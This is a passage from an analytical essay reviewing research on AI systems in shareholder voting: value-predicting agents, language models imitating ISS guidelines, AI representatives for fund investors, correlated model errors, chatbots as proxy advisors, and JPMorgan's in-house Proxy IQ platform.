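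It is also doubtful that chance decides close votes. Babenko and colleagues describe how managers use their access to early counts. In May 2009, for example, Jarden Corporation postponed the vote on a new share-based pay plan by a week, and the plan then passed by less than 0.3%. Management proposals were about 3.5 times as likely to pass narrowly as to fail narrowly. In *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, Bach and Metzger (2019) found that management also wins a disproportionate share of close votes on shareholder proposals, and concluded that researchers can't routinely treat such votes as random.

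Bakker and colleagues looked for an unusual cluster of results on either side of the threshold and found none. But they tested management and shareholder proposals together. If managers push their own proposals just above the threshold and keep shareholders' proposals just below it, the two clusters could cancel out.

Another practical problem is that investors don't know in advance which votes will be close. Bakker and colleagues trained a second model to predict this. When they used its predictions to choose the votes, the gain averaged about 0.7 points.

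They also followed share prices for 180 trading days. Among the closest votes where the AI expected the result to matter most, companies whose outcomes matched its advice outperformed the others by 13 percentage points. A year later, companies with matching outcomes also had faster growth in sales and profit margins. If the votes caused these differences, the results would answer the objection that a three-day price is too short-sighted a goal. But 13% of a company's value is an implausibly large effect for most single ballot items, particularly advisory ones. The result probably rests on fewer than a hundred votes, and companies that lose close votes may differ from those that win them.

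### Estimated recommendations from the advisors

In the same tests, share prices did no better when the outcome matched ISS's or Glass Lewis's advice than when it didn't. But Bakker and colleagues didn't have the advisors' actual recommendations, so they used estimates from *Imputing Proxy Advisor Recommendations* (Zytnick 2025), which infers them from the votes of funds that tend to follow each advisor. For example, suppose two funds each follow ISS 95% of the time, depart from its advice independently, and both vote against a proposal. If ISS was equally likely to recommend either vote, there is a 99.7% chance that it recommended "Against".

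Zytnick could estimate 96.4% of ISS's recommendations, with 99.6% accuracy, and 90.8% of Glass Lewis's, with 99.0% accuracy. Those rates cover all kinds of proposals, and close votes are probably the hardest to get right. If every error fell among the 2% of votes that were close, nearly a fifth of ISS's estimated recommendations in this study would be wrong. The true share is probably much lower, because Zytnick's method accounts for contested items. Any random errors would still make the advisors look less useful than they are.

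The estimates also cover only benchmark recommendations, and Hu and colleagues found that most funds receive customized ones. The study is therefore evidence that the advisors' standard policies don't raise share prices in close votes, but it isn't evidence that their clients get bad advice.

Bakker and colleagues also retrained the AI with each advisor's recommendation as an extra input. Adding ISS's recommendation made no clear difference, and adding Glass Lewis's made the AI's advice worse. They conclude that the advisors add no useful information. The extra input may instead have led the model to learn accidental patterns in its training data, an explanation they mention for Glass Lewis. If one more yes-or-no input can do that, the original model may not be very stable either.

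### Giving a language model ISS's guidelines

Lee and Souther used Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta that anyone can download, to make recommendations on 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. They told the model it was an analyst at a proxy advisory firm and gave it each proposal, the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's reply. Where they could match a proposal to an ISS guideline, they included the guideline with ISS's name removed. The model had to answer "For" or "Against" without explaining why.

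One example is a 2012 proposal at Abbott Laboratories that senior executives keep at least 75% of the shares they receive as pay until they retire. The sponsor pointed out that Abbott required its chief executive to hold only 175,000 shares, fewer than he had received in a single year. The board replied that executives have good reasons to diversify their savings. ISS's guideline is to decide case by case, considering among other things whether the company has a "rigorous" ownership requirement, which for a chief executive means shares worth at least ten times base salary. The text given to the model doesn't include the chief executive's salary or the share price, so the model would have to recall or guess them to apply that test.

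The model matched ISS on 75% of proposals with the guidelines and 71.7% without them. Lee and Souther conclude that the guidelines improved its performance, but the two figures cover different proposals. The 71.7% figure includes 619 proposals for which ISS had no guideline, and the model matched ISS on only 43% of those. Excluding those proposals gives a fairer comparison.

| Method, on the 4,566 proposals with a guideline | Matched when ISS said "For" | Matched when ISS said "Against" | Matched overall |
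|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without the guideline | 90% | 19% | 75.6% |
| Llama with the guideline | 85% | 33% | 75.0% |
| Always answering "For" | 100% | 0% | 80.3% |

The guidelines did not raise the overall match rate. They helped the model correctly identify more of the proposals ISS opposed, but it still missed two-thirds of them. Always answering "For" would have matched ISS more often than the model did, because ISS supports most shareholder proposals. A match rate of 75% is therefore weak evidence that a language model can do an advisor's job.

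Lee and Souther also compared the model's recommendations with shareholders' votes. Among proposals that ISS supported, average shareholder support was 40.2% if the AI supported them too and 33.9% if it didn't. But much of that gap comes from differences between types of proposal. When they compared proposals of the same type and adjusted for other characteristics, the AI's support was associated with a shareholder vote 1.3 percentage points higher, and ISS's support with one 19.6 points higher. Results were similar among mutual funds that often disagree with ISS.

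The comparison somewhat disadvantages the AI, because investors had seen ISS's advice but not the AI's. Still, Lee and Souther's analysis shows only that the two recommendations together predict support slightly better than ISS's alone. They overstate this result in a summary for ECGI, a European corporate governance institute, where they call the AI's recommendation more predictive of support than a positive ISS recommendation alone.

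### ISS's guidelines leave more to judgment

An agent that applies a voting policy needs clear rules, and ISS's rules have become less clear. In 2011 and 2012, under 15% of its guidelines for shareholder proposals called for a case-by-case decision, compared with nearly 45% by 2021. (The CLS Blue Sky Blog's figure of nearly 60% used a broader category.) In 2021, the AI matched ISS on 80% of proposals that ISS said it would "generally" support, but on only 62% of those it judged case by case.

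The share of guidelines that call for case-by-case decisions jumped from 12.5% in 2012 to 41.7% in 2013 and has grown little since. Some guidelines apply to many more proposals than others, so the share of proposals decided case by case is different. It rose from 13% in 2012 to 35% in 2013, then fell to 27% by 2021.

From 2010 to 2012, ISS opposed about 31% of the proposals that its guidelines said to support without exception. In 2013, it replaced most of those rules with softer wording. Lee and Souther worry that vaguer guidelines give ISS more room for favoritism, but ISS may have been using its judgment all along and only started to say so in 2013. Some of the apparent contradictions could also be errors in how Lee and Souther matched proposals to guidelines.

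### When companies hire governance consultants

Lee and Souther mainly wanted to check ISS for bias. If ISS opposes a proposal that its own guidelines seem to support, something else may have influenced it. Nearly all company boards oppose shareholder proposals, so a company that hires a governance consultant would want ISS to oppose them too.

For 507 proposals, the company disclosed hiring such a consultant. ISS opposed a proposal that the AI supported in 19.9% of those cases and 12.3% of the others. The gap remained at about 7 points after Lee and Souther adjusted for the type of proposal and for lasting differences between companies. The gap amounts to about 39 extra disagreements in 13 years.

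Li inferred the influence of consulting from how ISS reacted to competition from Glass Lewis, while Lee and Souther could see which companies reported using a consultant. But companies rarely name the consultant, who may have no connection with ISS. Lee and Souther explicitly do not claim that consultants buy favorable recommendations. They also found no clear effect on Glass Lewis's recommendations after the same adjustments.

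The AI supported 83% of proposals at companies with a consultant and 81% at the others, while ISS supported 73% and 81%. The AI found nothing in the texts to explain why ISS was stricter at companies with consultants. But it also missed two-thirds of the proposals that ISS opposed, so its failure to find a reason is weaker grounds for suspecting ISS. A consultant might, for example, have helped a company adopt part of what the sponsor wanted and describe the change elsewhere in its proxy statement. ISS's analysts would have read that, while the AI was given only the board's reply.

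The result is a reason to look more closely at those 507 proposals. Lee and Souther suggest using AI this way, to check advisors rather than replace them. An auditor could start with the roughly 100 cases where ISS opposed a proposal that the AI supported, and ask ISS which part of the guideline it relied on.

### Could the model have known the answers?

Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, three years after the last vote in the study, so its training text may include news about the votes and what happened to the companies afterward. Bakker and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their forecasts used only earlier votes. They used a language model only to sort proposals by topic.

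Lee and Souther told Llama to use only information from before the date of the proxy statement, and they believe it does so reliably. Other research gives less reason for confidence. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions and found both potential and limitations. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), which used Llama 3.3 among other models, developed a better way to give these instructions but warns that it can't guarantee that a model will forget later information. To obey, a model also has to know when each fact became public. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study in which language models remembered the dates of economic announcements only approximately.

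Language models can remember a lot of financial detail. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing values to within 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made far larger errors for later dates.

As a further check, Lee and Souther removed the names of all organizations from the texts, and the match with ISS rose slightly, to 76%. This is somewhat reassuring, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites research in which hiding such details didn't stop a model from recalling the answer. Other clues can also remain in the text. For example, a second Abbott proposal in the study names its chief executive, Mr. White, and describes his pay.

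Even so, memorization probably doesn't explain the 75% match. ISS sells its recommendations to clients, so few of them would have been in Llama's training text, and a model that had memorized them should have matched more of them than always answering "For" would.

Leakage is a bigger problem when the outcomes are public. Lee and Souther report that when Llama had supported an environmental or social proposal that failed, the company had a higher number of serious environmental or social incidents over the following year. Their two estimates imply 43% and 96% more. They think Llama had detected a risk that ISS missed. But this test used the versions with company names, and serious incidents make the news. Llama could have supported a proposal partly because its training data included coverage of the scandal that followed. Leakage could also explain part of its small success in predicting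 shareholders' votes, since companies publish the results.

The most reliable solution is to record an AI's recommendations before the meetings, which is how *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests economic forecasts. Since September 2025, Lee has run a free service that uses the same Llama model to advise on proposals people send in. It would not make a good live test because, according to its website, *Pilot Service*, it uses boards' past replies to similar proposals and may give different answers to the same proposal.

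### An advisor without fees can still be biased

Lee and Souther call their AI unbiased because no company pays it and it has no consulting business to protect. That removes one source of bias, but others can matter a lot. In their appendix, they gave the same 5,185 proposals, without guidelines, to Qwen3, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama, their main model, supported 87% and Qwen3 supported 8%. Fees can't explain this difference, so the models' training must have given them very different leanings.

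The guidelines narrowed the gap between the two models, with Llama supporting 82% of proposals and Qwen3 supporting 66%. An explicit policy therefore limits how much the choice of model matters, though the remaining gap would still change many votes.

Lee and Souther prefer Llama because it matches ISS more often. That makes sense if the aim is to imitate ISS, but not if it is to find out whether ISS is biased. A model chosen for agreeing with ISS is more likely to share any bias ISS has, including any in its guidelines. If consulting income led ISS to write a rule that suits its corporate clients, an AI that followed the rule perfectly would favor those clients too.

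The wording of the instructions also affects how often Llama agrees with ISS. When Lee and Souther told it to act as a fund manager instead of a proxy advisor, agreement fell from 75% to 72%. In an earlier version of the study, they told Llama that it worked for ISS, and agreement was 79%. They attribute the higher rate to the model's familiarity with ISS's practices.

Llama also has a financial tie, since its developer, Meta, is a listed company whose shareholders vote on proposals. Nothing in the study suggests that this affected the model, but an investor using Llama to vote at Meta's annual meeting would have reason to check.

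### What the AI should aim for

The value-predicting agent supported 12% of shareholder proposals, and Llama, following ISS's guidelines, supported 82%. The studies cover different years, and Bakker and colleagues used only close votes. But much of the difference arises because the two systems were designed to do different things, and both could be working as intended. ISS had a guideline to generally support requests for a report on greenhouse gas emissions unless, for example, the company already disclosed enough. The value-predicting agent opposed 98% of close proposals on emissions and climate reporting because it forecast that the share price would do better if they failed.

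The two studies also differ on how reliable shareholders' votes are. Bakker and colleagues treat the votes as often mistaken, and measure the AI by how much better share prices did when the outcome followed its advice. Lee and Souther treat the votes as an unbiased standard, and count it in the AI's favor when its recommendations predict shareholder support. An AI that shared shareholders' mistakes would therefore do better on Lee and Souther's test than one that corrected them.

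Making the models more accurate won't settle which goal is right. In the model of Câmara and colleagues, funds differ in how much weight they put on social returns. A system that maximizes the share price sets that weight to zero for everyone who uses it. It also relies on other investors' judgment, since a proposal that prevents a disaster in ten years raises today's price only if they see its value. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that shareholders may have other aims, and offer their AI as a way to measure what those aims cost, not as a guide to how people should vote. If the forecasts were reliable, a fund could use them to tell its investors roughly how much a climate vote was likely to cost them.

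When an agent follows a stated policy, investors can see its goal and check its votes against the text. But someone still has to write the policy, and where it leaves a decision "case by case", the model votes according to leanings that nobody chose. To avoid this, a fund could decide more of those cases itself and write the answers into a custom policy. If a Vanguard fund started using a value-predicting agent, its trustees would have to decide whether a three-day share price was the right goal, just as they now decide when to oppose a director.

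## Experiments with language models as voters and representatives

A fund that doubts whether the share price is the right goal could use AI to estimate what its investors want. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that would predict the investor's preferences and vote their part of the fund's shares.

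Few investors use the voting menus that funds offer, and those who do must accept a whole policy. Fulay and colleagues describe an investor who generally supports climate proposals but makes an exception for the industry she works in. No standard policy is likely to suit her, but an AI representative could learn the exception.

### From predictions to a fund's vote

An investor would answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions when she joined, and update her answers from time to time. For each ballot item, a language model would use her answers to estimate the probability that she would support it. The fund would multiply each investor's probability (p) by her share of the fund (v) and add up the results:

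support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their probabilities of supporting a proposal are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.40. Support weighted by ownership is then 0.275 + 0.06 + 0.08, or 41.5%.

Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. The investor with half the fund then counts as a yes and the other two count as noes, so support rises to 50%. Rounding can distort the total badly when many people lean slightly the same way. If 1,000 investors with equal holdings each had a probability of 0.55, adding the probabilities would give 55% support, while rounding them first would give 100%.

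The fund also has to decide whether to split its shares in proportion to its investors' support or cast them all with the majority. With 41.5% support, it would cast 41.5% of its shares in favor under the first rule and none under the second.

Investors would get an explanation of each vote and could correct their AI representative. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that people might still stop paying attention, and that it is legally unclear who is responsible when an AI misrepresents someone. They also leave it to later research to test how accurate the predictions are on real shareholder votes. Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys and political elections.

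### How well models predict individual people

In early experiments, researchers gave language models a few facts about survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 could in this way reproduce patterns in Americans' survey answers. Later researchers tried to imitate particular people. Park and colleagues held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave a model the transcripts.

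*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Park's model scored 83% on a general survey of attitudes, while a model given only demographic facts scored 74%. Each score is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 83% would mean that the model predicted about 66% of answers correctly.

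A larger test found that personal detail hardly helped. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in entirely new studies, and compared their answers with those of their "digital twins", models that had their earlier answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann give the results:

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
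|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 74.8% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| Nothing | 73.4% |
| Random answers, for comparison | 62.9% |

Accuracy here measures how close the model's answer is to the person's, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. A model can therefore score well by giving everyone a typical answer. The correlation between twins and people, which measures how well the model predicts who would score higher than whom, was only about 0.20.

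Kinzinger and Hartmann did better with 500 members of a long-running German survey. Their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation 0.59, and both improved with more information about a person. They may have done better because the survey covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often follows from another. An investor's earlier answers may similarly predict their view on a climate proposal that returns every year, but perhaps not on an unusual merger.

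*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) bears more directly on the choice between a menu and a representative. It used proposals from the programs of Lula and Bolsonaro, the rival Brazilian presidential candidates. A simple "bundle rule" predicted that people would prefer every proposal from the candidate on their side of politics, much as a voting menu treats an investor who picks a policy. Models trained on people's choices predicted better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants choosing proposals from Lula's program, all six models were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same program, which the rule cannot do.

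### Whose views the models miss

A model can predict most individuals correctly and still misrepresent the group. Suppose it is wrong about whether 15 out of 100 people support a proposal. Its count of supporters is off by only one if it mistakes eight supporters for opponents and seven opponents for supporters, but by 15 if it mistakes 15 supporters for opponents.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) found errors of the second sort within groups. The study had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, predict how Americans in a large academic survey had voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Both predicted about 85% of the 2020 votes correctly, and their overall totals were within about 3 percentage points of the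 real ones.

But Claude predicted that men would be 8.5 to 10.6 points more Republican than they were and women 3.3 to 8.6 points more Democratic, so the predicted gender gap was about three times the real one. It also overestimated how Republican people with at most a high school education were, by 4.7 to 10.8 points. Llama erred in the same direction for men and for less-educated voters in every election, so switching models would not have removed these errors.

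In 2016, Claude's errors for men and women almost exactly canceled out. They might not cancel out in a fund, which weights investors by how much money they have in it. If men owned 70% of a fund and Claude made the same errors, its overall estimate would be about 4 points too Republican (0.7 × 9.4 − 0.3 × 8.6).

The obvious remedies didn't work. Qi and colleagues ran each prediction five times and took the majority, but Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people, so averaging the answers instead of rounding to the majority changed a group's total by at most 1.5 points. Rounding could matter more if a fund asked the model for a probability. An instruction not to under-represent racial groups made matters worse. Claude's largest racial error in 2020, for Native Americans, rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although that group had only 89 people.

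Withholding some information worked better. When Qi and colleagues left out gender, Claude's largest error for men or women fell by 42%, and when they left out education, its largest error for an education group fell by 64%. Accuracy hardly changed. But leaving out race increased the average error across racial groups by about 40%. A fund would therefore have to check against its investors' real answers which facts about them help and which lead the model to stereotype them.

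Models can also fail to represent minority opinions. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) asked a model to recommend parties to German voters. For just under 70% of voters, the model chose the same party as a method based on experts' ratings of the parties. It recommended the right-wing AfD much more often than that method did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW, perhaps because they appear less often in its training text.

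Even within a group, simulated people agree with each other more than real people do. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found this for American views on abortion and immigration. In the digital twin study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. *CrowdLLM* (2025) describes the same problem in votes with many options, where models' votes concentrate on a few options and others get none. If 70% of a fund's younger investors support a proposal and the model predicts that nearly all of them will vote yes, the fund will overstate their support by up to 30 points.

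A fund that only needs a total across its investors might do better without individual representatives, though an investor would then have no representative to correct. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model how a group's opinions divide was generally more accurate than simulating its members one by one.

Accurate totals are also weak evidence that the individual predictions are right. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), simulated Czech voters produced election totals about as accurate as late opinion polls. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated voters in 363 real elections and found that they matched people's collective results better than their individual choices. Random errors cancel out in a total, but a model still misrepresents any investor whose vote it gets wrong.

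### Predicting a vote or judging someone's interests

Fulay and colleagues hope that an AI representative could eventually vote as an investor would if she had time to study each proposal. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on 100 invented American voters. As a "delegate", the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a "trustee", it scored how well a yes or a no would serve the voter in the short and long run, and chose the option with the higher weighted score.

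Suppose a trustee scores "yes" at 40 for the short run and 70 for the long run, and "no" at 60 and 50. If the short run has 80% of the weight, "no" wins by 58 to 46. If the long run has 80%, "yes" wins by 64 to 52. The person's vote therefore depends on a weight that someone else may have chosen.

On contested questions, trustees that emphasized the long run moved toward the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. With GPT-4o, agreement with that position rose from 63% to 83%, and with Claude Sonnet from 57% to 72%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was greatest for Republican and low-income voters.

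Where experts largely agree, as on the safety of vaccines, the same method moved votes toward the experts' view. So a trustee may help someone who is mistaken about the facts, but it can also replace their values with the model's. Because the voters were invented, no one could ask them whether they would have wanted the trustee's choice after more thought. The test is therefore better evidence of the models' leanings than of whether trustees serve people well.

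### What a test on shareholders would need

A model can predict someone's presidential vote fairly easily from their ideology. It may be much harder to predict how they would vote as a shareholder on an auditor or a pay plan. Somewhat encouragingly, *Individual Investor Ideology* (2025) found in real voting records that individuals' votes as shareholders are closely related to their political ideology.

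It also found that the recent share price strongly predicts how individuals vote, even on proposals whose quality is arguably unrelated to the price. A delegate that imitated investors accurately would have to copy this pattern, while a trustee would probably ignore the pattern.

A good test would record the AI's predictions first and then ask a random sample of the fund's investors to vote on the same items. It should compare the AI with simple alternatives, such as the fund's own policy. If 80% of investors agree with that policy on a typical item, a model that predicts 80% of their votes correctly is no more accurate than the policy. The test should weight errors by the size of each investor's holding to check whether the fund's total was wrong, and also count how many investors the AI misrepresented.

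The sample would have to include people who never vote, since an AI would most often represent them, but they have no past votes to compare with its predictions. Simulations can't establish what these investors would choose. They can still be useful before such a test, for instance by showing that two models disagree about the same investors or that a rounding rule changes the result.

Trials of AI representatives with real people have begun outside company voting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a system in which personal AI agents spoke for people in real group deliberations.

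### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If investors used many different models, the models' errors might cancel out, as the jury theorem requires, but that depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random errors. In another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

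Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. This shows that the models agree, but not that they are wrong, because 20 perfect judges would all interview the same quarter and leave the other 75% with none.

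*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studied yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to shareholder votes. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks with known answers, such as judging whether a computer program was correct. In their theory, a hidden score determines each vote, and all the models share part of that score. The correlation ρ is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if they always vote alike. It was about 0.6 between models from different families and typically close to 1 between runs of the same model.

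If each model is right with probability p, the chance that a majority is wrong approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the earlier example, 101 independent voters who were each right 60% of the time produced a correct majority 98% of the time. If the correlation between them were 0.6, the majority would be right only about 63% of the time, however many voters there were. For models that are each right 80% of the time, the limit is about 86%.

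Other tests had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that 30 estimates from different models were worth about as much as 1.65 independent ones.

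A fund that consults several models can still do somewhat better than a simple majority vote. Li and Hai adjusted the number of approvals required depending on whether a wrong approval or a wrong rejection was worse. For example, a fund that feared approving a bad merger more than rejecting a good one could require approval from six of seven models. The adjustment reduced the expected loss by about 16%, mostly because it weighed how bad each mistake was rather than because it allowed for correlated errors.

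Unlike these questions, political and social proposals often have no correct answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss policy questionnaire with those of members of parliament. On average, 19 leading models agreed with each other 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party.

The agreement largely disappeared when Barmettler gave models the official summaries of 48 real referenda. In German, Grok voted yes on 6%, Mistral on 17% and Llama on 65%. Grok and Mistral opposed progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have been averse to change in general. Mistral's votes also varied with the language used, and were the same in all four of Switzerland's national languages on only half of the referenda.

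Agreement on general principles therefore does not reliably predict how models will vote on specific proposals. This matters for AI representatives because an investor's answers won't cover every ballot item. On the remaining items, the model may vote according to its own leanings, which depend on which model the fund has chosen.

GPT-5.4 matched the actual result on 98% of the referenda, but its training text probably included news about many of them. Barmettler compared accuracy on votes held before and after the models' release dates and found no significant drop. But some models had only eight later votes, so a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

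### Four models as proxy advisors

Investors can also ask a chatbot for voting advice without telling it their preferences. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity to act as analysts in 49 proxy contests from 2023 to 2025 and recommend voting for management, voting for the activist or splitting the vote. They repeated each request on three days.

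All three work for Kekst CNC, a communications firm that advises companies on defending themselves against activists. In its press release for the study, Kekst CNC (2026) presents AI as a reason for companies to rethink their communications, and it sells advice on doing so. Its partner in the study, Five Blocks, manages online reputations.

| | Management | Activist | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, 49 contests | 37% | 45% | 18% |
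| Actual results, same contests | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| ISS, three-year average | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis, three-year average | 55% | 42% | 3% |

In the contests selected for the study, the models backed management less often than one of the two proxy advisors, which did so 50% of the time, and more often than the other, which did so 31% of the time. Kekst CNC concludes that AI favors activists more than the proxy advisors do, but the advisors' averages in the table cover a different set of contests.

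The models were told to use only information from before each vote, but a few answers mentioned the result. Knowing the results probably doesn't explain the tilt toward activists, since management won most of the contests. In an interview with Diligent, a governance software company, Kekst CNC suggested that activists write more pointedly than companies. The study didn't test this explanation, which it could have done by giving the models the same arguments in blander language.

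The models were less consistent than a proxy advisor, which normally publishes one recommendation for each policy. In 38% of the contests, a model changed its recommendation at least once over the three days. Two investors who asked the same chatbot might therefore vote differently. This would reduce herding, but only by making their votes partly random.

The models also cited support from ISS or Glass Lewis, the firms they might replace, in 71% of their recommendations for management and 58% of those for activists. An investor who replaces ISS with a chatbot may still be following ISS indirectly. These figures count the reasons the models gave, which may not be what determined their answers. Repeating the test without the advisors' recommendations would show how much the models depend on them.

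### Companies writing for AI readers

Much of what the models cited came from the two sides in the contest. Press releases made up 20% of the sources, automated reprints of them 11%, and company websites 20%. Leading business media made up only 6%. A reprint on a stock-market website can look like independent reporting even though a company or an activist wrote it.

Estin and colleagues therefore recommend that both sides put their main arguments, and any support from ISS or Glass Lewis, into press releases. The models almost never cited "fight decks", the long slide presentations that each side prepares for proxy advisors and investors. Estin and colleagues also suggest testing whether more press releases would influence the models further.

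The law firm Paul, Weiss, by contrast, expects large investors' AI tools to gather and analyze data independently. It thinks fight decks and public letters may therefore lose influence, and the two sides will argue more about which data and measures count. Kekst CNC's evidence covers only chatbots that search the web, and an investor's own system may use different sources, so both predictions could be right.

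Persuasion is a normal part of a proxy contest, but one investor can doubt a misleading press release even if others believe it. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* warns that if a few AI systems handled most votes, text written to sway a model could move many votes at once. Using several models would help only if the same text didn't sway them all, and their shared errors suggest that it might.

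## AI in use by asset managers, proxy advisors and online organisations

A large investor can build its own system instead of relying on whatever a chatbot finds online. JPMorgan's asset management business, which oversees $4.3 trillion, has done this for its votes at US companies. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* describes a company memo in which JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to stop using outside advisors for US votes. The firm replaced them with Proxy IQ, an AI system that analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. JPMorgan's staff still decide how to vote.

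### How JPMorgan replaced its advisors

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes how the firm stopped using proxy advisors for US votes in two steps. From the 2025 voting season, its staff no longer saw the advisors' recommendations, although the firm still bought their research and data. That year it also began building AI tools to assess and collect data from US companies' filings and to summarize the research. On April 1, 2026, it stopped using outside research and data for US votes.

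It kept an exception for conflicts of interest and for cases where rules require it to delegate the vote. A vote on the pay of JPMorgan Chase's own executives would be an obvious conflict. An in-house AI system can't remove that conflict, because the conflicted company owns the system.

Accounts of what Proxy IQ produces differ slightly. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, a memo by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues at the law firm Wachtell Lipton, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system gives portfolio managers recommendations. JPMorgan's own report mentions summaries and support for decisions. The difference matters because a portfolio manager can just accept a recommendation but still has to choose how to vote after reading a summary. JPMorgan says its stewardship team and investment staff make the decisions together, under the firm's voting guidelines.

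Large asset managers may have little time to consider each vote. JPMorgan voted on 100,672 items worldwide in 2025 and had 31 stewardship specialists at the end of the year. That is about 3,200 items per specialist, compared with about 2,500 at BlackRock, although JPMorgan's portfolio managers and analysts share the work.

Prominent votes get a lot of attention. Before Tesla's 2025 meeting, JPMorgan's staff met with the company four times about a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion for its chief executive. They objected that the first target for Tesla's market value required growth of only 7% a year, but eventually voted for the plan. JPMorgan's portfolio managers disagreed about executive pay at Goldman Sachs, so JPMorgan split its votes.

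Nobody can do this for 100,000 items. On a routine pay plan, the AI's summary may be most of what the decision-maker reads. If it omits an unusual severance clause, the omission could change the vote, even if the summary contains no recommendation. JPMorgan's description of the new process gives no figures for how often the summaries contain such errors.

### Did JPMorgan's votes change?

In 2025, JPMorgan opposed management on 10.5% of all items and on 15% of management's pay proposals. It was still using outside research in the US when it cast those votes, but its staff had already stopped seeing recommendations. Comparing its 2024 and 2025 votes would therefore test the effect of hiding the recommendations, and comparing 2025 with 2026 would test the effect of replacing the research.

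JPMorgan's US mutual funds publish their votes on Form N-PX, so outsiders can make these comparisons. But the comparisons could easily mislead, because the ballots changed too. Randall reported that the number of shareholder proposals fell again in 2026, while average support rose to its highest level in recent years. If the proposals that disappeared were the weakest, JPMorgan might support a larger share of the rest without having changed its standards.

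ISS also changed, cutting its support for social shareholder proposals from 46% to 13% between 2024 and 2026. Suppose JPMorgan supports ten of every 100 such proposals in both years, and ISS supports those ten as well. In 2024, ISS would also have supported 36 that JPMorgan opposed, so the two would have agreed on 64. In 2026, ISS would have supported only three that JPMorgan opposed, and they would have agreed on 97. JPMorgan would appear to have moved toward ISS just as it stopped buying ISS's advice, although only ISS had changed.

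A better test would compare the change in JPMorgan's votes with the change at similar managers that kept their advisors, using only items on which ISS's rules stayed the same. The difference might be small, because JPMorgan says it has long voted by its own guidelines and so may not have been following the advisors closely.

### From one recommendation to many policies

Wells Fargo has also decided to use AI to guide its votes, according to Langston, Lu and colleagues in *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss. They don't describe the system or say who approves the votes, so for now the decision is evidence of interest in AI but not of how well it works.

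Langston and colleagues expect the most immediate effect of AI to be a move from benchmark policies to custom ones that investors write with AI's help. Funds at the same manager might then vote differently from each other more often. This already happens without AI, but rarely. JPMorgan split its votes on 2,198 items in 2025, or about 2%. Langston and colleagues also expect voting policies to become less transparent.

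Glass Lewis is moving in the same direction. It plans to drop its benchmark recommendations and published policy guidelines starting in 2027, according to Braswell and colleagues. Its reason, ESG Today reports, is that investors in the United States and Europe increasingly disagree about sustainability and how to deal with companies.

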